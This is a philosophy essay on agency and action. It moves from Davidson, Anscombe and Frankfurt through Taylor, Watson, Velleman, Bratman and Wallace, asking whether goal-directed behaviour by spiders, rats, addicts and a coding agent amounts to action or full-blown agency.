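# Goal-Directed Behaviour, Full-Blown Agency and the Case of AI Systems

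## What counts as action, and what a threshold would separate

In philosophy, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the capacity to act or the exercise of that capacity. Nearly everyone agrees that adult humans are agents, but philosophers disagree about other things that pursue goals, such as spiders, rats, infants and, more recently, computer programs that carry out long tasks for their users. Many philosophers think that adult humans, unlike these others, can step back from a motive, judge whether to act on it, and then act on that judgement. Some reserve full agency for beings with this capacity, called reflective self-control. Their opponents reply that a spider crossing a table is already acting, and that the further abilities people have are not part of agency.

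Six cases illustrate the dispute. A thermostat turns the heating on when the room cools below 19 degrees. A spider walks across a table. A rat in a cage presses a lever and gets a food pellet. A man addicted to a drug hates his craving for it but takes the drug. A woman spends a month wondering whether to leave her job, decides to leave and hands in her resignation. A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, receives a bug report, changes the code, runs the tests and keeps revising until they pass.

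### From behaviour to intentional action

"Behaviour", the loosest term in the area, covers anything a thing outwardly does, including sneezes and reflex kicks. Purposive (or goal-directed) behaviour is behaviour that a being or device adjusts to bring about some outcome, whether or not a mind represents that outcome. Luca Ferrero, in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* (2022), gives some signs of it: only some of the available movements would bring the goal closer, and the agent makes up for obstacles and setbacks, does not give up at the first of them, and stops once it has reached the goal. The coding agent's behaviour shows all of these signs.

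A thermostat also shows these marks of goal-directed behaviour to some extent, so they start to look too broad. Ferrero suggests that we might want to exclude physical systems that simply tend towards an equilibrium, but he leaves open whether we can distinguish them by their outward behaviour alone or whether the goal must be represented internally. The thermostat does at least show the marks only weakly. It corrects one kind of disturbance in one way, and a candle under the sensor is enough to keep the heating off and leave the room cold.

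Action is narrower, covering only what a being does and not what merely happens to it or in it. Wittgenstein asked what there is to raising an arm beyond the arm's going up. Harry Frankfurt, in a 1978 paper that Butterfill quotes at length in *Lecture 14*, spoke of the "contrast between what an agent does and what merely happens to him". Frankfurt found the contrast in spiders too. A spider is doing something when it walks across the table, but not when a draught slides it along the same path.

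Intentional action is action done on purpose, and we usually explain it by what the agent wants, believes or intends. Ferrero points out that the word "intentional" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading means little more than goal-directed, perhaps with the added condition that the agent mentally represents the goal. The strong reading adds an understanding of goals as goals, a special knowledge of what one is doing, the ability to plan, and a readiness to give and ask for reasons. "The rat pressed the lever intentionally" may well be true in the weak sense and false in the strong one, so two people can argue about the rat without noticing that they mean different things.

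### Davidson's causal theory

Modern discussion of action starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). They differ on a great deal, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, they share what has become the standard conception of action. On this conception, intentional action is more fundamental than action, so we explain what an action is in terms of intentional action. The conception also closely ties acting intentionally to acting for a reason, which means acting in light of something that, from the agent's point of view, counts in favour of the act.

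Davidson's best-known example illustrates the first claim. I flip a switch, turn on the light, and unknowingly alert a burglar that I am home. On Davidson's view, I have done one thing that can be described in several ways. It is intentional under the descriptions "flipping the switch" and "turning on the light", but unintentional under "alerting the burglar". Alerting the burglar is still an action, because the same event is intentional under another description. Alvin Goldman counted the flipping and the alerting as separate actions, but he also held that the alerting is an action only because an intentional action generates it. Both accounts therefore require every action to involve something done intentionally.

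On the standard conception, if the spider never does anything intentionally, it never acts, however well it moves around. Defenders can avoid this result by presenting the conception as an account of one central kind of agency, which leaves room for more basic kinds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on agency describes this as the less demanding reading.

The standard conception does not settle what makes an action intentional. Davidson offered a causal theory to explain this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry illustrates with a man called Larry who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one at Gus's. Davidson called this pair, a desire for an end and a belief about how to achieve it, the primary reason for the action. It rationalises the action by showing what there was to be said for going, from Larry's point of view,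 and it also causes him to go.

A desire and belief can rationalise an action without being the reason the agent acted. Suppose Larry also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. That desire and belief would rationalise the trip just as well, but we can stipulate that he went for the haircut. Davidson thought the only way to explain the difference is to say that one pair caused the action and the other did not. Opponents of the causal theory must explain the difference some other way, a demand now called "Davidson's Challenge".

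Some of those opponents, including A. I. Melden, argued that desires and intentions could not cause actions. They relied on Hume's view that a cause and its effect are logically independent, and pointed out that a driver can't intentionally signal a turn without meaning to signal one. Davidson replied that the logical link holds between descriptions. We call a burn a sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun and the burn are still two separate things. Most philosophers have accepted this reply.

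The woman who resigns easily fits the causal theory. More surprisingly, so does the addict, because his desire for the drug and his belief that the syringe will deliver it together cause him to inject, whatever he thinks of that desire. The causal theory therefore does not require reflective self-control for action, and Frankfurt's argument from second-order desires starts from this omission. Whether the rat and the coding agent meet the theory's condition depends on whether they have beliefs and desires. Philosophers who think attributing beliefs and desires is justified wherever it predicts behaviour well have no obvious reason to exclude machines. Those who require internal states with the right representational content must first answer the harder question of whether a machine has such states.

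### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe instead identified intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. In her example, a man moves his arms up and down to operate a pump. He is operating it to pump water, and he is pumping water to poison the people in the house, because the water is poisonous and he believes their deaths would serve world peace. Each answer gives a wider description of what he is doing, and together the answers show the order of means and ends in his action. If he replies "I was not aware I was doing that", the question does not apply, and he is not acting intentionally under that description. This would be his reply if, for example, he was scaring a squirrel with his pumping and had not noticed.

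Anscombe, then, explains intentional action by a kind of knowledge rather than by its cause, as Davidson does. The man at the pump knows what he is doing without having to watch himself, just as I know what I am writing on the board but have to look to find out what you are writing. Her followers make this practical knowledge part of what an intentional action is. The argument from the reply "I was not aware" gives their view only limited support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action notes, people use such phrases to report a complete lack of awareness, so the argument shows at most that agents must have some awareness of their intentional actions, which is less than knowledge.

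Anscombe's test for intentional action consists in answering questions, yet she held that animals can act intentionally, though they cannot express an intention apart from the act. The coding agent presents the opposite difficulty. It can fluently answer "Why did you change that line?", but on her view the answer counts only if it shows a grasp of the action that the agent already had while editing, rather than a story composed afterwards.

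### The climber

The causal theory has its own problem, which Davidson was among the first to point out. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This desire and belief so unnerve him that his hands slacken and the rope slips from them. The desire and belief would rationalise letting go, and they caused his hands to let go, but the climber did not perform an action.

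Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. In another of Davidson's examples, the deviance occurs outside the body. A man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. The man acted, but the theory wrongly implies that he killed his enemy intentionally. A natural repair is to require that the outcome follow the agent's plan, which would exclude this case because the man did not plan the stampede. The climber's case is harder because he did not act at all. Causal theorists say that the mental states must cause the movement "in the right way", but Davidson himself doubted that anyone could spell out what the right way is.

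Some accounts of action require the intention to be the immediate cause of the movement. Others require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances. The climber would have released his hands in the same way even if the rope had been sticky, or if he had noticed a safety latch fastening it to his hips, whereas a man letting go on purpose would have released them differently. Frankfurt thought it was a mistake to look at what comes before the movement at all. On his account, a movement is an action because the agent guides it while it is happening. In a passage Butterfill reproduces, he complained that a theory about prior causes allows a person to lose all connection with his body's movements at the very moment his action begins.

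None of these proposals has won general agreement. The last two, sensitivity to obstacles and guidance in progress, are close to the marks of purposive behaviour, and a spider walking round a cup has some of both. If these are what the climber's loosening grip lacks, the best repair to a theory built for human reasons may extend it to many creatures that have no reasons. A causal theorist can resist this by specifying what must do the guiding. Kieran Setiya, for instance, requires that the agent's desire continue to guide the behaviour towards its object, which brings back the question of whether the spider has desires.

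### Three claims about a threshold

Aristotle granted animals voluntary movement but denied them *praxis*, or action proper, because he thought it requires deliberation. He allowed it only to mature human beings, which excludes children too. Whether he denied that animals act is partly a matter of translation, since present-day philosophers would call much of what he called voluntary movement "action".

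Later writers who speak of a threshold, a line that a being must cross to count as an agent in the full sense, often run three claims together:

- The no-action claim: purposive behaviour without reflective self-control is not action at all.
- The difference-in-kind claim: such behaviour differs in kind from full-blown agency, meaning agency that includes the capacity to assess and govern one's own motives.
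- The humans-only claim: only human beings are on the far side of the line.

The no-action claim does not entail the other two. Reflective self-control might come in degrees, as it seems to in a growing child, and "action" might be our word for the upper part of the scale, much as "adult" is for the upper part of the scale of age. The spider would then not act, even though it differed from us only in degree. Nonhumans might also reach the upper part. Angelica Kaufmann has argued that chimpanzees plan well enough to meet the conditions of one leading account of human planning. Her argument concerns planning rather than governing one's motives, but it shows how one can keep a demanding condition on agency and still dispute who satisfies it.

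Defenders of the no-action claim also need to say, and do not always say, whether action requires exercising reflective self-control or only having the capacity for it. If it requires exercising that control, most of what people do in a day is not action, since nobody steps back from their motives to change gear or butter toast. If the capacity is enough, a woman and a chimpanzee might reach for a banana in the same way, yet only hers would be an action, because of an ability she was not using. I do not think either result refutes the claim, but both count against it.

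One can hold the difference-in-kind claim and still say that spiders and rats act. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues for a division of this sort. Some actions an agent does without awareness of reasons, others because it is aware of reasons for them, and the two need different models of explanation, but they are both purposive action. Frankfurt is another example. His spider acts, and his persons have a structure of the will that other agents lack. Nothing in that structure mentions a species, either. It was Charles Taylor, building on Frankfurt in 1977, who assumed that the line between persons and the rest is essentially the line between human beings and the rest. (What a difference in kind amounts to is a further matter, which turns on whether the difference is one of kind or of degree and on what "sharp" is supposed to mean.)

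Finally, the claim that only humans are full-blown agents can be held on its own. Someone might think that rats act and that self-control declines gradually from humans to rats, but that only humans currently have enough of it to count as full-blown agents. Because this is a claim about which beings have enough self-control, a sufficiently reflective ape or machine would refute it without requiring any change to the philosophical account of agency.

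Davidson came close to holding all three, although the capacity he required was language-dependent thought rather than control over one's motives. Few philosophers follow him on animals, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action calls the view that animals are not agents "moribund". The decline of that view weakens the no-action claim, since on most accounts few animals, if any, have reflective self-control. It weakens the difference-in-kind claim much less, and many of the philosophers who abandoned Davidson's view of animals have kept that claim. Ferrero, for example, accepts that a dog chasing you is acting and may even have reasons, but adds that it would not be aware of them as reasons, so you could not ask it to justify the chase or hold it to account, whereas you could do both with a human pursuer.

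## Frankfurt's argument from second-order desires

A human pursuer, like the dog in a chase, may want two incompatible things, such as catching you and going home. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), Harry Frankfurt argued that a human being can also side with one such desire over another, and that anyone who does so is a person. P. F. Strawson had defined persons as beings with both consciousness and bodily characteristics. As McDonald recounts in the journal *Existenz*, Frankfurt objected that this definition includes animals too. He wanted "person" to pick out what we find most important and most problematic in our own lives, rather than membership of our species.

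### Three addicts

A first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want a cigarette. Frankfurt used "will" to mean the desire that actually gets a person to act. He was most interested in second-order volitions, which are desires that a particular desire should be one's will. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for heroin so as to understand his patients better. This is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition if he doesn't want the craving to make him take any.

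Frankfurt calls a being with first-order desires but no second-order volitions a "wanton". He thought that nonhuman animals and very young children are wantons, and that some adults might be. A wanton may reason well about how to get what he wants, but he never asks which of his desires should move him. A coding agent that keeps revising its code until the tests pass might turn out to be a wanton of this kind.

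Frankfurt compared three addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but also wants to stay off it. He wants to act on the second desire, but the craving is too strong. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he has no preference about which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it began to fade.

Suppose that the unwilling addict and the wanton addict have the same first-order desires, at the same strengths, and that both inject the drug. The unwilling addict has lost a struggle. The wanton has neither won nor lost, because he had no stake in the outcome. Since their first-order desires match, Frankfurt concluded that the difference between them must lie in the unwilling addict's second-order volition. (Over a longer period their behaviour might differ too, since the unwilling addict might sign up for treatment.)

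Frankfurt then connected this difference to free will. We act freely when we do what we want, and by analogy our will is free when it is the will we want. The unwilling addict's will is not free. Neither is the wanton's, according to Pomona College's notes on the paper, because he has no second-order volitions for his will to match. But only the unwilling addict can feel the lack of this freedom. Frankfurt thought the capacity to enjoy or lack a free will is a large part of what we care about in being persons, so he made second-order volitions essential to being a person.

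If the argument is sound, it gives us a condition on being a person, but not on acting, and Frankfurt did not claim otherwise. He defined wantons as "agents who have first-order desires but who are not persons", and the wanton addict, who prepares a syringe and looks for a vein, is clearly doing something. In a passage that Charles Taylor quotes in *What is human agency?*, Frankfurt even granted that some other species appear to deliberate and to "make decisions based on prior thought".

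Frankfurt's condition is also weaker than reflective self-control. The unwilling addict is a person because he cares which desire moves him, even though he cannot make himself act on the one he prefers. People also remain persons when they stop attending to their motives. *Frankfurt's Theory*, teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, extends the idea of wantonness to single actions, so that someone who scratches an itch with no view about whether that desire should move her acts wantonly but is still a person.

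Frankfurt wrote that no animal other than man appears to have the capacity for self-evaluation shown in second-order desires. This is a separate, empirical claim, and the comparison of the addicts does not support it.

### The spider and the coasting car

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt explained what it takes for an agent to guide a movement, and so for the movement to be an action. Di Nucci quotes the central passages in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*. According to Frankfurt, behaviour is purposive when some mechanism would correct it if anything pushed it off course. This mechanism must be independent, meaning that the cause of the disturbance does not also explain the correction.

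However, a purposive movement is an action only if the agent guides it. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen, but a mechanism in the body controls how far they widen, and the person does not guide it.

An agent can guide a movement without interfering with it. Frankfurt imagined a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never adjusts either. The car is still moving under his guidance, because he is ready and able to intervene if the movement starts to go wrong.

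A spider's walking passes this test. If a boy moves the spider's legs with strings, they may move in the same pattern, but the spider is not walking. Frankfurt took this to be the same contrast as that between raising your arm and having someone else lift it.

In *Mind and Reality Lecture 11*, Butterfill reconstructs this as an argument against the causal theory. The lives of spiders contain the same contrast between actions and mere happenings as the lives of humans. Spiders do not have intentions, so intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders. If the contrast is the same, intention cannot explain it in humans either.

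Butterfill first told his students that no amount of research would show that spiders have intentions, a remark he has since marked "oops" in his notes. Some jumping spiders take detours that look planned, walking away from their prey to reach it from behind. But he thinks the best premise to attack is that the contrast is the same for spiders and people. A follower of Davidson could say that spiders and people are both active when they walk but that different things make them so, just as birds and aeroplanes both fly but by different means. Frankfurt prefers a single account because a theory built around our own special faculties may miss what human action shares with that of other creatures. That is a good reason to look for a single account, but it does not prove that one exists.

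Frankfurt also needs to say when guidance belongs to the agent. As Butterfill points out, a web's structure guides the spider walking on it, and roads guide drivers. Frankfurt said that a person does not guide their pupils because the person cannot be identified with the mechanism that controls them. He cannot mean "identified" in his 1971 sense, in which people identify with a desire by wanting it to move them, because a spider has no such wants. He presumably means that the guidance comes from the creature as a whole and not from some part of it, but he did not work this out.

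### Whether the two papers fit together

The 1978 paper is about which movements are actions and the 1971 paper is about which agents are persons, so on this reading they are compatible. A wanton acts whenever it guides its own movements, so the no-action claim is false, but the difference-in-kind claim remains open.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, it is unclear whether Frankfurt meant his account of persons to replace the standard causal theory or to extend it. By 1978, at least, he seems to have wanted neither. He rejected the causal theory even for the simplest actions, and his account of persons could build on the guidance view instead.

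The unwilling addict is a harder case. Frankfurt wrote in 1971 that such a man could say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) went further and compared some intrusive thoughts and impulses to bodily spasms, which merely happen to us. But the addict steers the needle towards the vein and will try again if he misses, so the movement of his hand is not a spasm. The papers are consistent only if we say that he is active in moving his hand but passive with respect to the desire behind the movement. This seems a fair description of addiction, but it means that an action can be fully the agent's own doing even when its motive is not his own.

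In the 2005 lectures, Frankfurt also withdrew some of what he had earlier granted to animals. He now held that unreflective animals cannot make decisions or treat anything as a goal, since both require a mind that can divide itself and examine its own contents. He still thought that an insect dodging his hand behaves intelligently because it continually adjusts its movements to the circumstances, which is close to his 1978 description of purposive behaviour. The insect would therefore still be acting, although it would have no goals in Frankfurt's new, narrower sense.

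(In a separate paper, Di Nucci argues that the guidance account is incompatible with Frankfurt's 1969 attack on the principle that people are responsible only for what they could have avoided doing. That dispute does not bear on the 1971 paper.)

### Taylor on strong evaluation

In 1977 Taylor argued that Frankfurt's distinction captures only part of what is special about human agents. People evaluate their desires in two ways, which he called weak and strong evaluation. *Strong Evaluation Down the Decades* (Meijer, 2018) illustrates them with someone eating ice cream on a beach. When she chooses between vanilla and strawberry, she evaluates weakly, simply going with the one she feels like having. If she sees a child drowning, she regards the desire to save the child as worthier than the desire to finish her ice cream, rather than just weighing one against the other, and would think something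 was wrong with her if she stopped caring. In this strong evaluation, we class our motives as noble or base, profound or superficial, and so on. To be a full human agent, Taylor wrote, is "to exist in a space defined by distinctions of worth".

Strong evaluation is more demanding than Frankfurt's condition. An addict who wants not to be moved by his craving, but only because the drug is expensive, has a second-order volition, yet he may not be making any distinction of worth. Strong evaluation also seems to require a language in which to contrast the cowardly with the brave, so animals and infants are even less likely to be capable of it.

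Taylor took something like the humans-only claim for granted, so he looked for a capacity that would explain it. His account may well describe what we admire in people, but it does not show that acting requires strong evaluation. A shrewd man who decides everything by convenience may be shallow, but he still buys houses, breaks promises and changes jobs.

### Watson's objection

Gary Watson had already raised the best-known objection to Frankfurt in *Free Agency* (1975), where he asked whether someone could be a wanton with respect to his second-order desires. Suppose the unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him to act, but does not care whether this second-order desire prevails. It is a desire like any other, and adding it to the conflict merely increases "the number of contenders". If we say it represents his own standpoint because he has a third-order desire in its favour, we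 can ask the same question about the third-order desire, and so on without end.

Frankfurt anticipated the regress and wrote in 1971 that a person can end it by identifying "decisively" with a first-order desire, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson thought this was arbitrary if it meant only that the person refuses to go any higher. If the commitment does make the desire the person's own, then the commitment, rather than the orders of desire, explains why it is theirs. People can also commit themselves directly to a course of action, without any second-order desire.

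Watson bases his own view on a distinction between desiring something and valuing it. For example, a squash player who is losing badly has an urge to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet but sees no value in doing so. A person's values are the ends and principles he would describe, in a calm and honest moment, as making up a good life. He acts unfreely when his desires move him independently of those values.

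This seems closer than Frankfurt's account to how people deliberate. The woman who spent a month wondering whether to leave her job was mostly thinking about the job rather than about which of her desires should prevail. Once she judged that leaving was best, she would also want her desire to leave to prevail, but this second-order volition came from the judgement and was not the source of the judgement's authority.

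Values also do better at stopping the regress. We can step back from some of our values, but only by relying on others, so we cannot step back from all of them at once. It is less clear that values always represent the agent's own standpoint. Someone may judge that a quiet, prudent life would be best, yet wholeheartedly pursue a risky one without feeling that an alien force has taken him over. Watson conceded in 1987 that his account had been too rationalistic about such cases.

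The objection leaves a gap between people and animals. Watson wrote that we normally think "the Brutes" have no values and that only appetite and perhaps passion move them. If he is right, people and animals may still differ in kind, but the difference lies in the capacity to judge what is worth doing.

### Frankfurt's later answers

Frankfurt returned to the regress in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), where he compared making a decisive commitment to deciding to stop checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking it for ever, but she can reasonably stop once she is confident that she would keep getting the same result. Similarly, a person's commitment to a desire is decisive if he makes it without reservation, in the belief that further reflection would not change his mind.

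The comparison with checking a sum shows that the committed person need not stop at an arbitrary point, but it doesn't show that the desire he stops at has any special authority. Checking a sum is useful because the sum has a right answer. Frankfurt did not think there is a right answer of this kind about what to want. He held in the 2005 lectures that things are important to a person only because they make a difference to something he cares about. The committed person can therefore be confident that his preferences are stable, but someone with a stubborn prejudice can be confident of that too.

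In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt gave a different answer. He said a person is wholehearted when he is satisfied with his higher-order desires, meaning only that he has no tendency to change them. This stops the regress, since the absence of a tendency is not another desire and needs no endorsement. But as the philosopher Michael Bratman objected, a person may lack that tendency because he is depressed or exhausted. Frankfurt had tried to exclude such cases by requiring the satisfaction to come from the person's understanding of his own state of mind. This raises Watson's question again, now about why that understanding should represent the person's own standpoint.

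By 2005 Frankfurt required less for a desire to count as a person's own. He said that people can accept their motives "in weary resignation", and that identifying with the contents of one's own mind is "the default condition". On this view most of our desires are ours without any effort, and we make an effort only when we try to reject one. This is more plausible than supposing that we endorse each motive with a higher-order desire, but it makes persons harder to distinguish from wantons. A contented dog does not try to reject its desires either. If its contentment differs from a person's, it is because the person could have reflected on their desires and objected to them. Frankfurt's threshold for personhood then depends less on having second-order desires than on being able to form them.

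Frankfurt can therefore stop the regress, but he has not explained why the remaining desires should count as the agent's own view. Scanlon, in *Reasons and Passions*, calls the sense in which a desire is truly someone's own the elusive "quarry" of many of Frankfurt's articles. The argument about the spider does not depend on this explanation, and neither does the observation that the unwilling addict cares about something the wanton is indifferent to. Theories of full-blown agency do depend on it, and David Velleman, who thought that people can disown almost any motive, looked for a motive that they cannot disown.

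## Velleman and Bratman on what makes an action the agent's own

In "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992), Velleman argued that the standard causal theory of action leaves out the agent. On that theory, desires and beliefs cause the movement, but the person in whom this happens does not seem to do anything.

Velleman imagines meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend makes some offhand remarks, Velleman's replies become sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over the previous weeks into a decision to end the friendship, and that this decision had made his replies hurtful. He had noticed none of this at the time, and he might now say that it was his resentment speaking, not he.

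The standard theory seems to count this as an ordinary action, because his desires caused a decision and the decision caused the words that carried it out. The case also differs from that of the climber whose nerves make him drop the rope, since the resentment led to well-chosen insults that had the intended effect. Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, notes that Velleman also relied on cases of addiction and compulsion, such as Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

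Velleman concluded that desires and beliefs can cause behaviour without "the agent's being involved". He thought the standard theory describes, at best, defective actions and leaves out "human action par excellence", in which the agent takes part.

Some philosophers, such as Roderick Chisholm, say that in a real action the person causes something directly, and that no event inside the person explains this. Velleman rejected this view because he wanted to fit agents into a world where events are caused by other events. So he looked for a mental state that does what we ordinarily think of the agent as doing.

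### Slips, activities and actions

In the introduction to his collection *The Possibility of Practical Reason* (2000), Velleman divided what people do into three kinds. Mere behaviour, such as a hiccup, just happens in the body. Mere activity has a purpose and comes from the person's desires and beliefs, but the person does not control it in the way we control what we do for reasons. In full-blooded action, the person also has this control.

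Velleman took his examples of mere activity from Freud. In one, the president of the lower house of the Austrian parliament opens a session by declaring it closed, apparently because he wishes it were over. As the blog post *Velleman on Action and Knowledge* (2008) notes, this doesn't quite fit the standard theory, because the president knows he cannot close the session just by saying so.

Another of Freud's stories fits better. His sister told him that his inkstand did not match the rest of his desk and that he should get a nicer one. Soon afterwards he swept the lid of the inkpot onto the floor and broke it, with a movement that looked clumsy but missed all the valuable figurines nearby. Freud suspected that he had done it so that she would buy him a new inkstand. If so, his desire for a new inkstand and his belief about how to get one caused a well-aimed movement, but he had not decided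 to break anything.

Seifert (2011), in an essay also called *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, explains that Velleman thought the standard theory correctly describes purposeful activity but nothing beyond it. Velleman did not think Frankfurt's second-order desires could supply what was missing, because people can be alienated from those too. He required the agent to respond to a motive as a reason for acting, not just to favour it.

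### The motive behind reflection

When people deliberate, they consider their motives and add their support to some of them. A mental state that plays the agent's role must be what drives this process. According to Speaks, Velleman inferred that this state cannot itself be open to review, since the agent could then fail to identify with it, and something else would have to do the reviewing.

Velleman proposed that the desire to act in accordance with reasons makes an action the agent's own. When I ask whether to act on my ambition, my loyalty to a friend or even my moral principles, I am looking for reasons, so this desire is already at work. If I managed to get rid of it, I would no longer be deliberating at all, so I would not have disowned it in the way an agent can disown other motives.

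Velleman's account of reasons makes this desire less abstract, so it may be easier to see how it could move someone. *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason* (Velleman 2004) defines a reason for doing something as a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense, meaning that the agent could explain doing it. "Because I'm happy" is a reason for whistling, even though whistling need not be a means to anything. The fact that you don't need new shoes is a reason against buying them, because it makes the purchase harder to understand.

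On this account, people want to know what they are doing, and they make sure of it by not acting until they know what they are going to do. Once they expect to do something, they are also inclined to do it, because doing it makes the expectation true. In an earlier book, *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman described someone who is walking up Fifth Avenue, suddenly can't think what he is doing there, and stops until he remembers.

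In the quarrel, Velleman thought he was trying to settle a disagreement, so his desire to understand what he was doing did not control his attempt to end the friendship. If he had noticed his resentment and continued with full awareness of it, he might have used the same words, but saying them would have been his own action.

Velleman compared the drive to understand to the point between your eyes from which you see. You can look at that point in a mirror, but you are still looking from it. Similarly, you can examine the drive as if it were just another fact about your mind, but you use the drive to examine it. Someone can stop being an agent for a while, for example by dozing off, but anyone who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating.

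However, people who cannot disown a motive do not necessarily approve of it. Velleman conceded this in 2004 and asked why the drive to understand has "rational authority as opposed to brute motivational force". He borrowed an answer from the philosopher Nishiten Shah, who thought that we accept norms for belief that endorse and strengthen the way our minds already work. Velleman suggested that people similarly adopt the norm of doing what makes sense, and that having this norm makes their behaviour easier to understand. This explains why many people would accept the norm, but it is less clear why the norm should bind someone who finds it unattractive.

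Speaks raises another problem. Agents plausibly cannot lose the desire to act for reasons, but this desire does not help them choose when there are reasons on both sides. A desire to act for the best reasons would help, but people can lose that desire and remain agents. Velleman's later account can partly avoid this problem, since some options make more sense than others. But it then seems to favour whatever best fits the agent's picture of himself. A man who knows he is a coward can easily explain running away, but that ease of explanation does not seem to be a good reason to run.

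### Plans and policies

Bratman agreed with Velleman that the standard theory does not explain how people govern themselves, but he did not think the solution had to be a motive they cannot disown. *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (Bratman 2000) describes adult humans as purposive agents who also reflect on their motives, make plans and policies that organise what they do over time, and see themselves as lasting beings who begin, continue and finish long projects.

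He had developed his account of planning in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he argued that an intention is not just a strong desire combined with a belief. Suppose the woman who is thinking of leaving her job decides on Monday to resign on Friday. She stops asking whether to resign and starts asking how, and she turns down a project that would begin next month because it does not fit her plan. A desire to resign, however strong, would have none of these effects if she still regarded the question as open.

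A policy is a plan for a recurring kind of situation, such as a plan to wear a seat belt whenever one is in a car. Bratman called some policies self-governing. These specify which of the agent's own desires to treat as providing a justification when deciding what to do. For example, someone might have a policy of ignoring his wish for revenge when he disciplines his staff, even though he expects to go on having that wish.

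Bratman wanted these policies to solve two problems, which he distinguished in *Two Problems About Human Agency* (2001). The first is to explain why some attitudes have the authority to speak for the agent. The second is to explain what it is for an agent to treat a desire as a reason. A self-governing policy directly addresses the second, because it is a policy about what to treat as a reason.

To solve the first problem, Bratman drew on Locke's idea that psychological connections, such as memories, make someone the same person over time. Plans and policies help create these connections. When the woman hands in her resignation on Friday, she is carrying out an intention she formed on Monday, when she was relying on herself to do so. Self-governing policies connect her deliberation over much longer periods, because they lead her to give the same considerations similar weight across months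 and years. Bratman argued that these policies, unlike a passing desire, can therefore speak for a person who lasts through time.

This argument avoids the regress that Watson found in Frankfurt's account. A policy gets its authority from its role in the person's life, so the person does not need a further policy in favour of it. Bratman did require the person to be satisfied with the policy, which means roughly that it does not conflict with their other self-governing policies. A policy can speak for a person who is free to revise or abandon it, just as a lawyer can speak for clients who are free to dismiss her.

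But many things that last are not authoritative. A man's fear of flying can shape where he lives, works and goes on holiday for forty years, and he may still regard it as an affliction. Bratman can reply that the fear merely persists, while a policy has the function of organising thought and action over time, and people rely on it for this purpose. This reply distinguishes policies from phobias, but it deals less easily with someone who has followed a parent's strict rules since childhood and has never had a policy that conflicted with them. The rules organise her life, but they may express her parent's point of view more than her own.

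In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) later examines how much continuity self-government requires. He uses Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. The young man decides to stay, then changes his mind and decides to fight. Each decision reflects something he values, so he governs himself at both times. However, Bratman thinks the young man governs himself less well over time than if he had kept to his first decision.

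One argument for this view is that intentions function to connect what people do at different times. Bratman admits that this is inconclusive, since a critic could say that an intention has this function only while the agent thinks there is a strong case for the plan. He therefore adds a comparison with people who act together. Two people painting a house each intend that they paint it partly through the other's intention, and they try to make their plans fit together. Someone who follows through on a plan is related to his earlier self in a similar way, although his earlier self cannot respond to what he does now. The comparison helps to explain why people value continuity. But it gives the young man little reason to stay if he now thinks he chose badly at first, and Bratman accepts that sticking to a plan when there is conclusive reason to change it can be mere stubbornness.

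### A cigarette at a party

Suppose a woman gives up smoking in January and adopts a policy of giving her cravings no weight when she decides what to do. In March a friend offers her a cigarette at a party. She wants it but says no.

According to the standard theory, her desire to stay healthy and her belief that refusing would help together caused her to refuse. Velleman would add that she thinks of herself as someone who has given up, so "I don't smoke" makes sense of her refusal, and her desire to do what makes sense reinforces her desire to be healthy. Bratman would say that her policy guided her deliberation by preventing the craving from counting as a reason to accept, though she might still notice it and even find it hard to ignore.

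Now suppose she is absorbed in conversation and lights the cigarette before she realises what she is doing. On both accounts, her behaviour is purposive, but she does not fully exercise her agency.

The two accounts give different results if she accepts the cigarette knowingly. She thinks she ought to refuse, but she has had a terrible week and is longing to smoke. Her week and her longing make sense of her smoking, so Velleman can say that she smokes for a reason and that her smoking is a full-blooded action. He considers it an advantage of his view that people can act for reasons while failing to do what they think they have most reason to do. Bratman can agree that she smokes intentionally, but she is moved by a desire that she has a policy of disregarding. If that policy still represents her standpoint, she is not governing herself.

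Both verdicts are plausible. She would be lying if she said that someone else had smoked the cigarette, but she also seems to have failed to control herself. Velleman's account may better explain what makes the action hers, and Bratman's may better explain what it would have meant for her to govern her motives. In that case, the accounts conflict only if "full-blown agency" has to mean both.

### Wallace on reflective self-control

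R. Jay Wallace approached self-control by asking when it is fair to hold people responsible. In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), he argued that a responsible person must have the powers of reflective self-control, which are the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to regulate one's behaviour in light of them. These are general powers, so people still have them when they fail to use them. The woman at the party may have had the power to refuse, even though she smoked. For responsibility, at least, Wallace thinks the threshold should depend on having the capacity for self-control rather than on exercising it.

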